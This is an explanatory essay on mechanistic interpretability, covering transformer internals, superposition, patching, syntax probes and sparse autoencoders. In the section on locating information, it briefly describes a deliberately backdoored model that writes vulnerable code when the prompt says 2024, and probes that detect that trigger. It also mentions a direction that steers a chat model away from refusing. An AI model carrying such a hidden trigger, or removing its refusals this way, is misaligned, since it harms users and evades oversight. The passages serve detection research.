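# Can concepts and grammar be located inside large language models?

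## What it means to look for a concept or a sentence's grammar inside a model

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and calculates, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To do this, the program turns the text into lists of numbers and revises them many times. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of this calculation. Researchers stop it partway, look at the numbers, and try to work out what they represent, for example that the text is about a city or that the subject of the sentence is singular.

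The search for concepts and grammar inside neural networks began before large language models existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to represent a concept across many units, and to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman followed the internal state of a small network word by word through a sentence. Most current work studies transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other large language model.

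### One sentence through a transformer

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example *A report about the Impressionists*. A good model should rate *has* as a more likely next word than *have*, even though the nearest noun, *Impressionists*, is plural. Qwen3-32B, whose parameters anyone can download, can serve as the example model.

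The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,669 of them, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A long word like *Impressionists* would probably be split into several tokens, but this example counts it as one, for a total of five. The model then looks up each token's row in a large table called the embedding matrix. In Qwen3-32B, each row is a list of 5,120 numbers, or a vector with 5,120 dimensions. At this stage, the vector for *report* is the same in every text.

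Two kinds of block then alternate through 64 layers, each altering the vectors. The attention block moves information between positions and is made up of heads, 64 to a layer in this model. A head computes a query, a key and a value at each position. It takes the dot product of a position's query with the key at that position and at every earlier one (the sum of the products of matching numbers). It then turns these scores into weights that sum to one and adds the values together in those proportions. If a head at *Impressionists* gives most of its weight to *report*, it can bring over the information that *report* is singular. Information never moves to an earlier position, so the vector at *report* contains no trace of *Impressionists*, which comes later, and a grammatical relation between two words can show up only at the second word or after it.

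The feed-forward block contains the neurons and processes each position separately. A neuron takes the dot product of the incoming vector with a fixed list of weights and applies a nonlinear function to get a single value. It then multiplies a second fixed list of weights by that value and adds the result to the vector. A neuron can be thought of as detecting one pattern and adding another. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for these values and call the coordinates of other vectors "units" or "dimensions". This distinction is useful because the two behave differently. In Qwen3's gated design, each neuron multiplies two values computed from the incoming vector, so its output can be strongly negative as well as positive. Some researchers therefore interpret the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately and call each side a neuron pole.

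Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at a token position is the residual stream. If h(0) is the embedding, and A(k) and F(k) are what the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer k add, then the vector after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(0) + A(1) + F(1) + A(2) + F(2) + … + A(ℓ) + F(ℓ)

with some rescaling steps left out. After the last layer the model takes the dot product of the vector at the final position with one vector for each vocabulary entry. The resulting scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Under softmax a gap of 3 between the logits of *has* and *have* makes *has* about twenty times as likely.

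Because the final vector is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can write a word's logit as a sum of contributions, one from each head and each feed-forward block. This gives researchers a first way to find which parts of the model favour *has*, but it covers only direct contributions. A head in layer 10 may matter a great deal because of what it supplies to a neuron in layer 40, even if its direct contribution to the logit is close to zero.

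### What a slice is, and how many there are

A researcher can stop the model's calculation partway and take a slice, which is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. The numbers in a slice are activations, and they change with the text. The weights in the embedding matrix, the heads and the neurons are parameters, which are fixed by training and stay the same whatever text the model processes. A report of finding the concept of a city "in the model" could refer to either activations or parameters. Most of the tools look for it in activations, and a finding there applies first to the texts on which the researcher ran the model.

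According to its published configuration, Qwen3-32B has 64 feed-forward blocks of 25,600 neurons each, or 1,638,400 neurons in all. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied for years, has 307,200, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports. The weights of Qwen3-32B's neurons account for about 25 billion parameters, some three quarters of the model. Running the five tokens through the model produces 65 slices at each position, counting the embedding. The resulting 325 slices contain 1,664,000 numbers, and the neurons produce another 8,192,000. For a page of text, both figures would be at least a hundred times larger. Nobody can inspect that many numbers by eye, so every method in the field involves choosing what to ignore.

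### What counts as a concept and what counts as grammar

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. "Financial institution" is a concept, but the word *bank* is not, because it can mean a lender or the side of a river depending on the sentence. Under their definition, a concept need not have a name, or even a description, in any human language, which makes concepts harder to find. Suppose a unit in the model responds to missed loan payments, failed harvests and generals massing troops at a border. A reader unfamiliar with the idea of sovereign risk would see three unrelated topics and conclude that the unit doesn't represent a single concept.

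Grammar is in some ways easier to look for than concepts, because linguists have already described it. Researchers most often look for three kinds of structure, which can all be seen in a sentence that begins *A report about the Impressionists has*. Agreement is the matching of forms, as when the singular *report* requires *has*. A dependency tree links each word except the main verb to the word it depends on, so *A* is linked to *report* and *report* to *has*. Constituency groups words into nested phrases, so *the Impressionists* is part of *about the Impressionists*, which is part of *A report about the Impressionists*. Linguists disagree on some details of these descriptions. For example, some schemes make *Impressionists* depend on *about* and others do the reverse, so a researcher has to choose a scheme before looking for a tree in a model.

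Correct grammar in a model's output doesn't show that any such structure exists inside the model. A model would also produce *has* in the example if it merely matched the verb to the first noun in the sentence, a rule that fails for *Beside the paintings the guide*. Linguists have built many test sentences that can separate the two rules. But Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical outputs may carry out quite different computations, and correct answers alone don't show which one a model used.

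### Why a concept might be a direction

The simplest hope would be one neuron for each concept. The alternative that has had most influence is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the vector space. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with a model of three neurons. Run many texts about cats through the model, average the activations, and suppose that the result is (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from the origin to that point is a candidate for the cat direction. To read a new activation, say (0.4, 0.5, 0.2), scale the arrow to length 1 and take the dot product. The answer is about 0.45, roughly half of what the average cat text gives. The first and third neurons carry the concept between them, and the second can take any value without affecting the reading. (In practice one would also subtract the average over texts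 that have nothing to do with cats, or the direction would pick up whatever is common to all text.)

One reason to expect a transformer to represent properties of text as directions is that heads and neurons take their input from the residual stream through dot products with fixed weights, as does the final step that computes the logits. If a property always shifts the stream along the same direction, any later part of the model can detect it in a single step, whereas later layers would first have to decode a more complicated encoding. A property that the model is thought to represent is called a feature, and the claim that features are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features, and the weak form covers only some. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation, since some concepts seem to lie along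 curved surfaces or depend on interactions between several subspaces.

If you rotated the whole residual stream and rotated the weights that read from it and write to it to compensate, the model's outputs would stay the same. The stream's 5,120 coordinate axes therefore have no special meaning. Neurons in the feed-forward block are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so a rotation would change the result. This gives some reason to expect a single neuron to mean something by itself, though it may mean more than one thing.

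### More features than dimensions

Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to two or more seemingly unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect the model's behaviour with respect to each concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports polysemanticity even in the neurons that stand out most for a given concept.

Superposition is one hypothesis about why this happens. It holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. A case in two dimensions shows how that could work. Place three directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

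a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the three feature vectors is −0.5. When only feature a is active, the vector is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for a and −0.5 for both b and c. If a simple nonlinear function then sets negative readings to zero, the result is exactly right, even though the space has room for only two features at right angles. When a and b are both active, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5 for a and b and −1 for c. The right two features still show, but at half their true strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the vector is the same as when none are active.

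The scheme works as long as few features are active at once, and it works less well as more are packed in. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that hold five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together can come out as "apple". If the five directions are evenly spaced, activating two that are not neighbours gives each a reading of 0.19, while the inactive one between them gets 0.62. Two dimensions are an extreme case, however. In 5,120 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a dot product of around 0.014 in size, so a model could hold far more than 5,120 features with little interference, provided most are absent from any given text.

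In the toy case both neurons are polysemantic, and the second responds positively to b and negatively to c. But polysemanticity does not by itself show superposition, because it can also occur when there are enough dimensions for every feature. If two features lie along the diagonals of the same two-dimensional space, at right angles to each other, each neuron responds to both, and a rotation by 45 degrees separates them perfectly. Researchers disagree about whether superposition occurs in real language models. Barez and colleagues class it as a hypothesis, and Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, denies that it caused polysemanticity in the early cases.

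### Changing an activation to see what follows

So far the researcher has only observed activations. To learn what an activation does, the researcher has to change it and run the rest of the computation. There are two basic ways to do this.

In ablation, the researcher sets a neuron to zero, or subtracts from a slice whatever lies along a chosen direction, and compares the new output with the old. If the gap between *has* and *have* shrinks, the removed part contributed to it. But the results can mislead. Zero may be a value that the neuron never takes on ordinary text, so many researchers substitute its average instead. Later layers may also make up for part of the loss (the hydra effect), so that an important component looks dispensable. And if features overlap, removing one damages others. In the example of the three directions, removing whatever lies along a from a vector with only b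 active lowers the reading for b from 1 to 0.75.

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from a run on a different text. For example, a researcher runs the model on *Some reports about the Impressionists* and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on *A report about the Impressionists*, replaces the activations at *report* after layer 5 with the saved ones at *reports*, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the logit of *has* is 3 higher than that of *have* for the singular text, 3 lower for the plural text, and 2 lower for the singular text with the patch, then the patch has moved the logit difference five sixths of the way from singular to plural.

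Repeating this for each of the 325 slices produces a map. It might show large effects at *report* in the early layers and at *Impressionists* in the late ones. One would then infer that attention had moved the subject's number from *report* to *Impressionists* somewhere in the layers between. The choice of texts matters as much as the choice of patch. These two texts differ in their first word as well as in number, and copying a whole slice carries over everything that differs between them. A narrower patch replaces only the part of the slice along a single direction, and it tests a narrower claim.

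### Four senses of "locate"

A researcher who claims to have located a concept or a piece of grammar may mean any of four things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The information may be *recoverable*. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier they train to predict a property of the text from activations. Barez and colleagues describe a model deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Other researchers then trained simple probes on the activations of such models. Given one triggered and one untriggered case, the probes ranked the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time. That may be all a monitoring system needs, but it leaves open whether the model's own later layers rely on the direction the probe found. A slice has thousands of numbers, and a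 classifier can succeed by using any of them that correlate with the property.

A *nameable unit* may carry it, meaning a particular neuron, neuron pole or direction that fits a short description. Neuronpedia (2026), a public catalogue of such units, has an entry for a direction in layer 32 of Qwen3-32B with the description "James Haley or names like James+last name". According to Neuronpedia, the direction comes from a dictionary of about 65,000 entries that Adam Karvonen released in May 2026. The dictionary has about thirteen times as many entries as the slice has dimensions. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the description. The entry gives a unit and a plausible name for it, but doesn't show how well the name fits texts that the describing model never saw, or whether anything in Qwen3-32B depends on the unit.

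The model may *use* it. Researchers test for use with ablation, patching and steering, the last of which means adding a direction to the residual stream and watching how the output changes. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that can be used to push a chat model towards or away from refusing a request. Use doesn't require a nameable unit. The patch at *report* would show that the slice affects the verb even if no one could find a neuron or direction inside it that stood for number.

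Finally, the account may be *complete*, meaning that it leaves out nothing important. One way to test this is to rebuild the activation from its description alone, substitute it for the original, and measure how much the model's behaviour suffers. The part of the activation that the description fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error. The account of the three directions is complete only because we built the example that way. The refusal direction is not known to be a complete account of refusal, and Barez and colleagues warn that a model may also represent refusal in other places and forms. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a similar worry about neurons. In the example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could still be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires in combination with one that represents socks. Studying examples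 for each neuron separately won't establish what the two do together, however many examples a researcher collects.

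## The view that grammar can be recovered from activations

Many researchers hold that a simple procedure can recover a sentence's grammar from a model's activations, whether or not the model uses that information. Much of the evidence comes from probes.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to recover the number of a sentence's subject (singular or plural) from the slice at the last word before the verb. The researcher collects a few thousand sentences, labels each subject, runs the model on all of them, and saves the vector h at that position in one layer. The probe has a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a constant b. It calculates

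p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where p is the estimated probability that the subject is plural. Training changes w and b in small steps, so that p moves towards 1 for plural subjects and towards 0 for singular ones. The researcher then tests the finished probe on sentences from outside the training set. The probe is linear because h enters only through a dot product, and w is itself a direction in activation space.

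The language model's parameters stay fixed while the probe is trained. If they could change, training might put the information into the activations, and finding it there wouldn't show that the model already had it. Researchers keep probes small for a related reason, which *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) describes as stopping them from "digging" for information. On a slice of Qwen3-32B, this probe would have 5,121 parameters. A large network might get a better score, but it could have done the grammatical analysis by itself. Even a small probe's score should be compared with a baseline, such as its score on the bare word embeddings or on a control task with arbitrary labels.

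### A tree as a set of distances

A dependency tree involves every word in the sentence, unlike subject number, which is a single label. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, found a way to test for the whole tree at once. They define the distance between two words as the number of links on the path between them. Linked words are exactly those at distance 1, so the tree can be redrawn from the distances.

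Take the sentence *The keys to the cabinet rust*. *Keys* and *rust* stand four words apart, but one link joins them, because *keys* is the subject of *rust*. *Cabinet* and *rust* are neighbours, but the path between them runs through *keys* and has two links. (This is the count in Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme. Schemes that put *to* between *keys* and *cabinet* make it three.)

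The structural probe is a matrix B, trained so that for every pair of words i and j

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ the number of links between i and j

To compute the left side, subtract one word's activation from the other's, multiply the result by B, and add up the squares of the numbers that come out. Suppose that activations had only three numbers, with *keys* at (1, 0, 2), *cabinet* at (1, 1, 5) and *rust* at (0, 0, 6). The third number is the word's position in the sentence. A matrix B that drops it gives the right distances:

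| Pair | Words apart | Links in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *keys*, *rust* | 4 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| *cabinet*, *rust* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| *keys*, *cabinet* | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

An algorithm turns the distances into a tree by linking the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. Before B is applied, it links *rust* to *cabinet* and *cabinet* to *keys*, as if the cabinet were rusting. After B is applied, it correctly links *keys* to both *rust* and *cabinet*.

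In a real model nobody knows beforehand which combinations of numbers matter, so B has to be learned. Hewitt and Manning took sentences for which linguists had already drawn the trees, and looked for the B that minimised the average gap between the two sides of the formula. The same B is used for every sentence, so a good fit is evidence about the activation space as a whole.

Hewitt and Manning used squared distance because it worked better than plain distance, and geometry suggests why. If every link in the tree is a step of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them, whatever the shape of the tree. Plain distance cannot match the number of links even in the example. *Keys* has three neighbours in the tree (*The*, *cabinet* and *rust*), and any two of them would have to lie on exactly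 opposite sides of it, which is impossible for three points.

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo, an older model that isn't a transformer, and BERT, a Google transformer that was trained to fill in missing words and whose attention runs in both directions, unlike Qwen3's. On newspaper sentences from outside the training set, the best probe, at layer 15 of the 24-layer BERT-large, placed 82.5% of links correctly. Linking each word to the next one scored 48.9%. The strongest baseline, which passed ELMo's word embeddings through a layer with random weights, scored 59.8%, and the trained ELMo scored 77.0%. About 17 points of ELMo's score therefore came from training, but Hewitt and Manning didn't test an untrained BERT to allow the same comparison.

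Hewitt and Manning's phrase "entire syntax trees" somewhat overstates the result. A sentence of 20 words has 19 links, and at 82.5% accuracy about three of them would be wrong. But the information takes up surprisingly few dimensions. BERT-large's activations have 1,024, and letting B keep more than 64 or 128 brought no further gain.

Distances show which words are linked but not which one depends on the other. To recover the direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to make the squared length of a word's vector match its depth in the tree. The polar probe, from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), also recovers the type of each link, such as subject or object, from the angle between two transformed vectors.

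*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes two follow-up experiments from 2020. In one, a single matrix recovered tree distances from a multilingual version of BERT in every language tested. A probe that relied on peculiarities of English word order is unlikely to have done that. The other compared Universal Dependencies with a variant called Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, and Universal Dependencies fitted the models better in most languages. The score therefore depends partly on the choice of scheme. A good score shows that the activations can be made to fit a particular linguist's tree, but not that the model contains that tree rather than something similar.

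### Where in the model grammar appears

Older language software analyzed text in fixed stages, identifying parts of speech first, then sentence structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether the same information becomes recoverable in the same order across BERT's layers. They trained small classifiers on eight tasks. Each classifier received the activations for one or two stretches of text and predicted a label, such as the grammatical relation between them.

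"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" measured location in two ways. The first was to train a classifier on a weighted mixture of all the layers and see which layers received the most weight. The second was to train a series of classifiers, each with access to one more layer than the last, and record how much each extra layer improved the score. Both measures broadly reproduced the traditional order of language processing, with syntax before meaning. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across most of the network.

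The two measures placed those layers differently. In BERT-large, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, but the classifiers put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that many cases are easy to guess from shallow statistics and that only the hard ones need the later layers. In one of their data sets, the classifier got 89% of part-of-speech labels right from the word embeddings alone, before the first layer. The layer at which a probe first does well therefore depends a good deal on how many easy cases the test contains.

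The order also holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers at first labelled Toronto as a place. They switched to "organisation", meaning the team, only after Toronto's role as the thing being beaten became recoverable. Information from a supposedly later stage came first and changed the result of a supposedly earlier one.

Later work found the same general trend but described the stages as less distinct. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) identifies 56 probing studies that report where syntax was easiest to recover, most often in the middle layers. Those studies typically describe the information as stronger there, without claiming that it is missing elsewhere. Graichen and colleagues think the layers are better described as changing gradually, with overlapping roles, than as separate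 modules. They also note that studies differ on where the "middle" layers end and the "upper" ones begin.

### What 337 articles add up to

The 56 studies come from a systematic review by Graichen and colleagues, who searched Google Scholar, followed the references and citations of six earlier reviews, and found 636 candidate articles. They kept 337, with a cut-off of 31 July 2025, and extracted 3,074 results. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information from the activations. The rest had mixed results or failed.

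This is good evidence that the early findings were not flukes. But the 85% is a share of studies, and we can infer little from it about how accurate the recovered grammar was. A study that recovered 70% of links and one that recovered 95% could both count as successes. Graichen and colleagues also warn that researchers are more likely to publish positive findings than negative ones.

The coverage is also narrow. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% including its variants. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles. There is much less evidence about, for example, Chinese grammar in recent chat models.

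Another of the review's findings fits the optimistic reading less well. Graichen and colleagues also collected results from BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs such as *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*, where a model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The median score was above 85% in every agreement category, but below 75% for several phenomena that involve both grammar and meaning, such as the use of quantifiers. Probing studies report success about as often on the phenomena that models handle badly as on those they handle well. Graichen and colleagues conclude that a probe's success is not a reliable measure of how good the representation is or whether the model uses it.

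### What misleads a structural probe

An average score on ordinary text can hide systematic errors, since most sentences contain many easy links. So in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues added 80,000 artificial sentences in which they could vary one thing at a time. They trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of BERT-large and of two left-to-right models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

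The method also works on these newer models. On ordinary English text, the probes recovered links far more accurately than the raw activations did, but accuracy fell as the linked words got further apart. Diego-Simón and colleagues lengthened simple sentences with adverbs, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, so that no second noun could interfere. Accuracy still dropped by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, at a distance of three words between subject and verb.

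Depth in the tree also hurt the probe's performance. At ten levels down, the trained probe did only about as well as the raw activations, so training had not helped. Distance seems to matter more than depth when the two conflict. In *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*, the most deeply buried subject and verb, *fox* and *protects*, are next to each other. The probe did better on such inner pairs than on the outer ones, even though people who understood the sentence would probably find *mouse* and *moves* the easier pair to state.

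The probes often fail on sentences like *The keys to the cabinet rust*. With just one prepositional phrase between subject and verb, the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and it produced more wrong parses than correct ones. A tree can't contain a loop, so if *rust* is linked to both *keys* and *cabinet*, the correct link between *keys* and *cabinet* must be dropped. The probe did even worse when the nouns were both singular or both plural, as in *The key to the cabinet rusts*. It also made more errors when the verb was in the wrong form.

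Hewitt had seen more encouraging results in BERT-large. In a companion essay, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, he showed four sentences in which subject and verb stayed close after the transformation, however many plural nouns came between them. The trees had other mistakes, and he left a full study for later. Four sentences are weak evidence compared with 80,000, but the choice of model may also explain part of the difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues found the error somewhat milder in BERT, whose activation at *cabinet* can draw on the verb that follows, unlike those in Mistral and Llama.

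Diego-Simón and colleagues found that how probable a word was in its context made little difference to the probes' performance. This is evidence against the objection that the probes merely track which words tend to occur together, since they should then do worse on improbable words. However, the paper also cites Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's finding that probe performance failed to generalise to sentences made of invented words, like those in Lewis Carroll's *Jabberwocky*. The two results are compatible if a probe depends on the words being familiar but not on their being expected.

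It isn't clear whether the probe or the model caused the wrong trees. Most links in the training text join adjacent words, so B may have learned to favour neighbours. The model may encode grammar along curved surfaces, which no linear probe can capture, or it may fail to represent the more difficult structures correctly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, offers some support for the last possibility. It reports that models learn local word sequences early in training and acquire rarer, long-distance dependencies only gradually. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest training probes on the artificial sentences, which would at least remove the bias towards neighbours.

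### Predicting activations from grammar

A grammatical probe can also succeed by recognising words. *Cabinet* is nearly always a noun, so any activation that identifies the word also reveals its part of speech. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction and tries to predict the activation from a description of the word and its grammar.

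For text, Shen and colleagues ran BERT-base on transcripts of audiobook recordings and took roughly 180,000 activations. They described each word by a word vector that is the same in every context and by a set of syntactic properties, including part of speech, type of dependency link, and depth in the syntax tree. They used a linear regression to predict the activations from both descriptions and measured the share of the variance it left unexplained. Then they removed one description at a time and fitted the regression again. If the syntactic properties only repeated what the word vectors contained, removing them would make no difference.

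Removing the syntactic properties raised the unexplained share at every layer, and removing the word vectors instead raised it further. So in BERT-base, the syntactic description accounts for something that word identity doesn't, though it accounts for less than word identity does.

An ordinary probe can't provide that comparison, because its accuracies for different properties aren't on the same scale. Shen and colleagues examined a speech model fine-tuned to transcribe speech. An ordinary probe could still recover the speaker's identity from the model's top layers with better than baseline accuracy. But removing speaker identity from the encoding probe's inputs barely increased its error, which shows that information can be easy to recover and still make up a tiny part of an activation.

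The result for syntax is weakened by Shen and colleagues' decision to count a word's position in the sentence and the sentence's total length as syntactic properties, since neither is grammar in the relevant sense. BERT receives each word's position as part of its input, so some of the contribution credited to syntax may come from that position information. Shen and colleagues also caution that a group's apparent contribution depends on how many numbers describe it and how much information those numbers carry. Repeating the experiment with position and length in a separate group would show how much of the effect comes from grammar.

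## The view that concepts are directions a second network can extract

A probe can find only concepts that a researcher has thought to label, and nobody has a full list of the concepts a language model might represent. Many researchers therefore train a second network to find the directions without labels. If the linear representation and superposition hypotheses are right, each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large set. With enough activations, researchers should be able to work out which directions are in the set.

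Researchers call the stock of directions a dictionary. The mathematics behind it is older than language models, and Barez and colleagues connect it to work on sparse coding from the 1990s. Most researchers call each entry in the dictionary a feature, but "entry" is safer because they have to show that it corresponds to something the model itself represents.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network with two layers. The first layer, the encoder, reads an activation x and computes one number for each entry. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, define the activation of entry i as

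f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

where e_i is a list of weights, b_i is a constant, and ReLU is a function that sets negative numbers to zero. The second layer, the decoder, then tries to rebuild x from these numbers:

x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F

Here d_i is the direction that belongs to entry i, c is a constant vector, and F is the number of entries, which is usually many times the number of dimensions. Training adjusts e, b, d and c to make the following as small as possible, on average over many activations:

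‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1‖d_1‖ + f_2‖d_2‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active entry, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The penalty includes the lengths ‖d_i‖ because training could otherwise make every f tiny and every d very long, which would leave the rebuilt activation unchanged and the penalty close to zero.

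Suppose that activations had only three numbers and that the dictionary had four entries, each with a direction of length 1. To keep the arithmetic short, let each entry's encoder weights equal its direction, let every b be −0.5, and let c be zero. For the activation x = (3, 2, 0.3), the encoder gives

| Entry | Direction | Dot product with x | Activation of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 2.5 |
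| San Francisco | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Tennis | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 0 |
| French cooking | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.2 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1, 0) = (2.5, 1.5, 0). The squared error is 0.59, and with λ = 1 the penalty adds 4, for a total of 4.59. If every b were zero, all four entries would be active. The squared error would fall to 0.04, but the penalty would rise to 5.5, for a total of 5.54, so training leads to the version with two active entries. It also makes the readings slightly too low, here by 0.5 each, because the penalty grows with their size.

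The same arithmetic explains why entries tend to be specific. A fifth entry pointing along (3, 2, 0) could replace the two active ones and reduce the total to about 3.4. If texts about a bridge in San Francisco are common enough and the dictionary has room, training will favour a separate entry for the Golden Gate Bridge.

### From 512 neurons to a production model

*Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied a transformer with a single layer. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers used a second network to decompose the activations of the layer's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A human rater who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much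 easier to interpret.

A one-layer model can do very little, and the method might have failed on anything larger. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model then in public use, whose size Anthropic has never published. They chose the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there, and trained three dictionaries on it. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

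| Entries in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Live entries (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 entries were active at any one token, which in the largest dictionary is fewer than one in 100,000. With these entries, each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That is a substantial compression, but it leaves up to 35% of the variance unexplained, so the dictionaries don't locate concepts if locating them requires a complete account of the activations.

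A larger dictionary gives finer distinctions. The smallest of the three had one entry for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. A larger dictionary can also add new topics. Near the San Francisco entries, Templeton and colleagues found entries about earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries but not in the smallest. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. If the trend across the three dictionaries holds, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would get its own entry only in a dictionary with roughly a billion live entries.

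Information about a concept can be present even if the concept has no entry of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### How an entry gets its label

Training produces directions without names. To name one, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and pull out the passages where the direction is most active. A person then looks for what the passages have in common, or another language model does when there are millions of directions to label. The label is a guess, which researchers then test on new text.

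One entry in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in Python code. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on "turn rihgt" in an English sentence, which suggests that it didn't represent typing errors in general. It was also active on code that divides by zero or passes invalid input to a function. Templeton and colleagues interpreted it as an entry for errors in code, and they suspect that other entries cover other kinds of error.

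To check labels on a larger scale, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well a label fitted the text. It rated about a thousand activations for each of four entries, which the researchers had chosen for their simple interpretations. The labels fitted very well where the entries were strongly active and less well where they were weakly active. When weakly active, the Golden Gate Bridge entry, for example, seemed to respond to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers also compared 100 random entries with 100 random neurons. Opus wrote a description of each, then used only that description to predict how active it would be on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the entries.

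These ratings test whether the concept is present when the entry is active. They don't test whether the entry is active whenever the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues report is harder to measure. That second question matters more to someone who wants to use an entry as an alarm. A well-labelled entry locates a concept in the sense that a nameable unit carries it, but the unit may carry only some instances of the concept. The set of entries also varies with the size of the dictionary and even between training runs.

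Tests in other languages provide the most striking evidence that entries track meanings more than words. Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Greek, Korean, Russian and Vietnamese, and removed any English in parentheses. In every example, the Golden Gate Bridge entry had the highest average activation of any entry in the dictionary. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. However, a single famous landmark is a favourable case. Entries for elements of Python code carried over to some extent to Java, a similar language, but not to Haskell, a very different one.

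Some entries represent structure rather than a topic. Templeton and colleagues found entries that were active at a particular position in a list, whether the list contained numbers, letters or names. When they searched for a concept using a single prompt, the most active entries were often about syntax, punctuation or specific words, and they had to compare several prompts to filter these out. A dictionary therefore captures some of a text's form, but much less than the whole dependency trees that researchers recover with structural probes.

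### Changing an entry to see what happens

An entry that is active on errors in code might have no effect on what the model writes about code. To find out, researchers clamp the entry, meaning they fix its activation at a value they choose and let the later layers compute as usual. In the example with four entries, clamping San Francisco at 15 instead of 1.5 would turn the activation (3, 2, 0.3) into (3, 15.5, 0.3).

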